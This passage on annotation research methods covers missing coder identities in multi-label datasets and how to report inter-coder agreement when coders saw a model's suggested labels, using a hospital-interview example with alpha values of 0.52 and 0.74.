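Coder identities are often missing too. In 7 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues tested, each item had several labels but no record of who gave each one. Their test doesn't need this information, but it is needed to use the Dawid-Skene method or to calculate the error correlation between two coders. Pseudonyms such as "coder 3" would be enough if each coder keeps the same one throughout the dataset.

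For the hospital interviews, the whole statement could be short: "Five coders labelled 200 randomly chosen answers without suggestions (alpha 0.52). They then saw the model's labels for those answers and could revise their own (alpha 0.74). They labelled the other 800 answers with suggestions visible from the start. The consensus is a majority vote. The data include all first labels, suggestions and final labels." The team should give 0.52 as its evidence that different people reach the same label from the codebook. The 0.74 measures agreement after everyone had seen the same suggestions.
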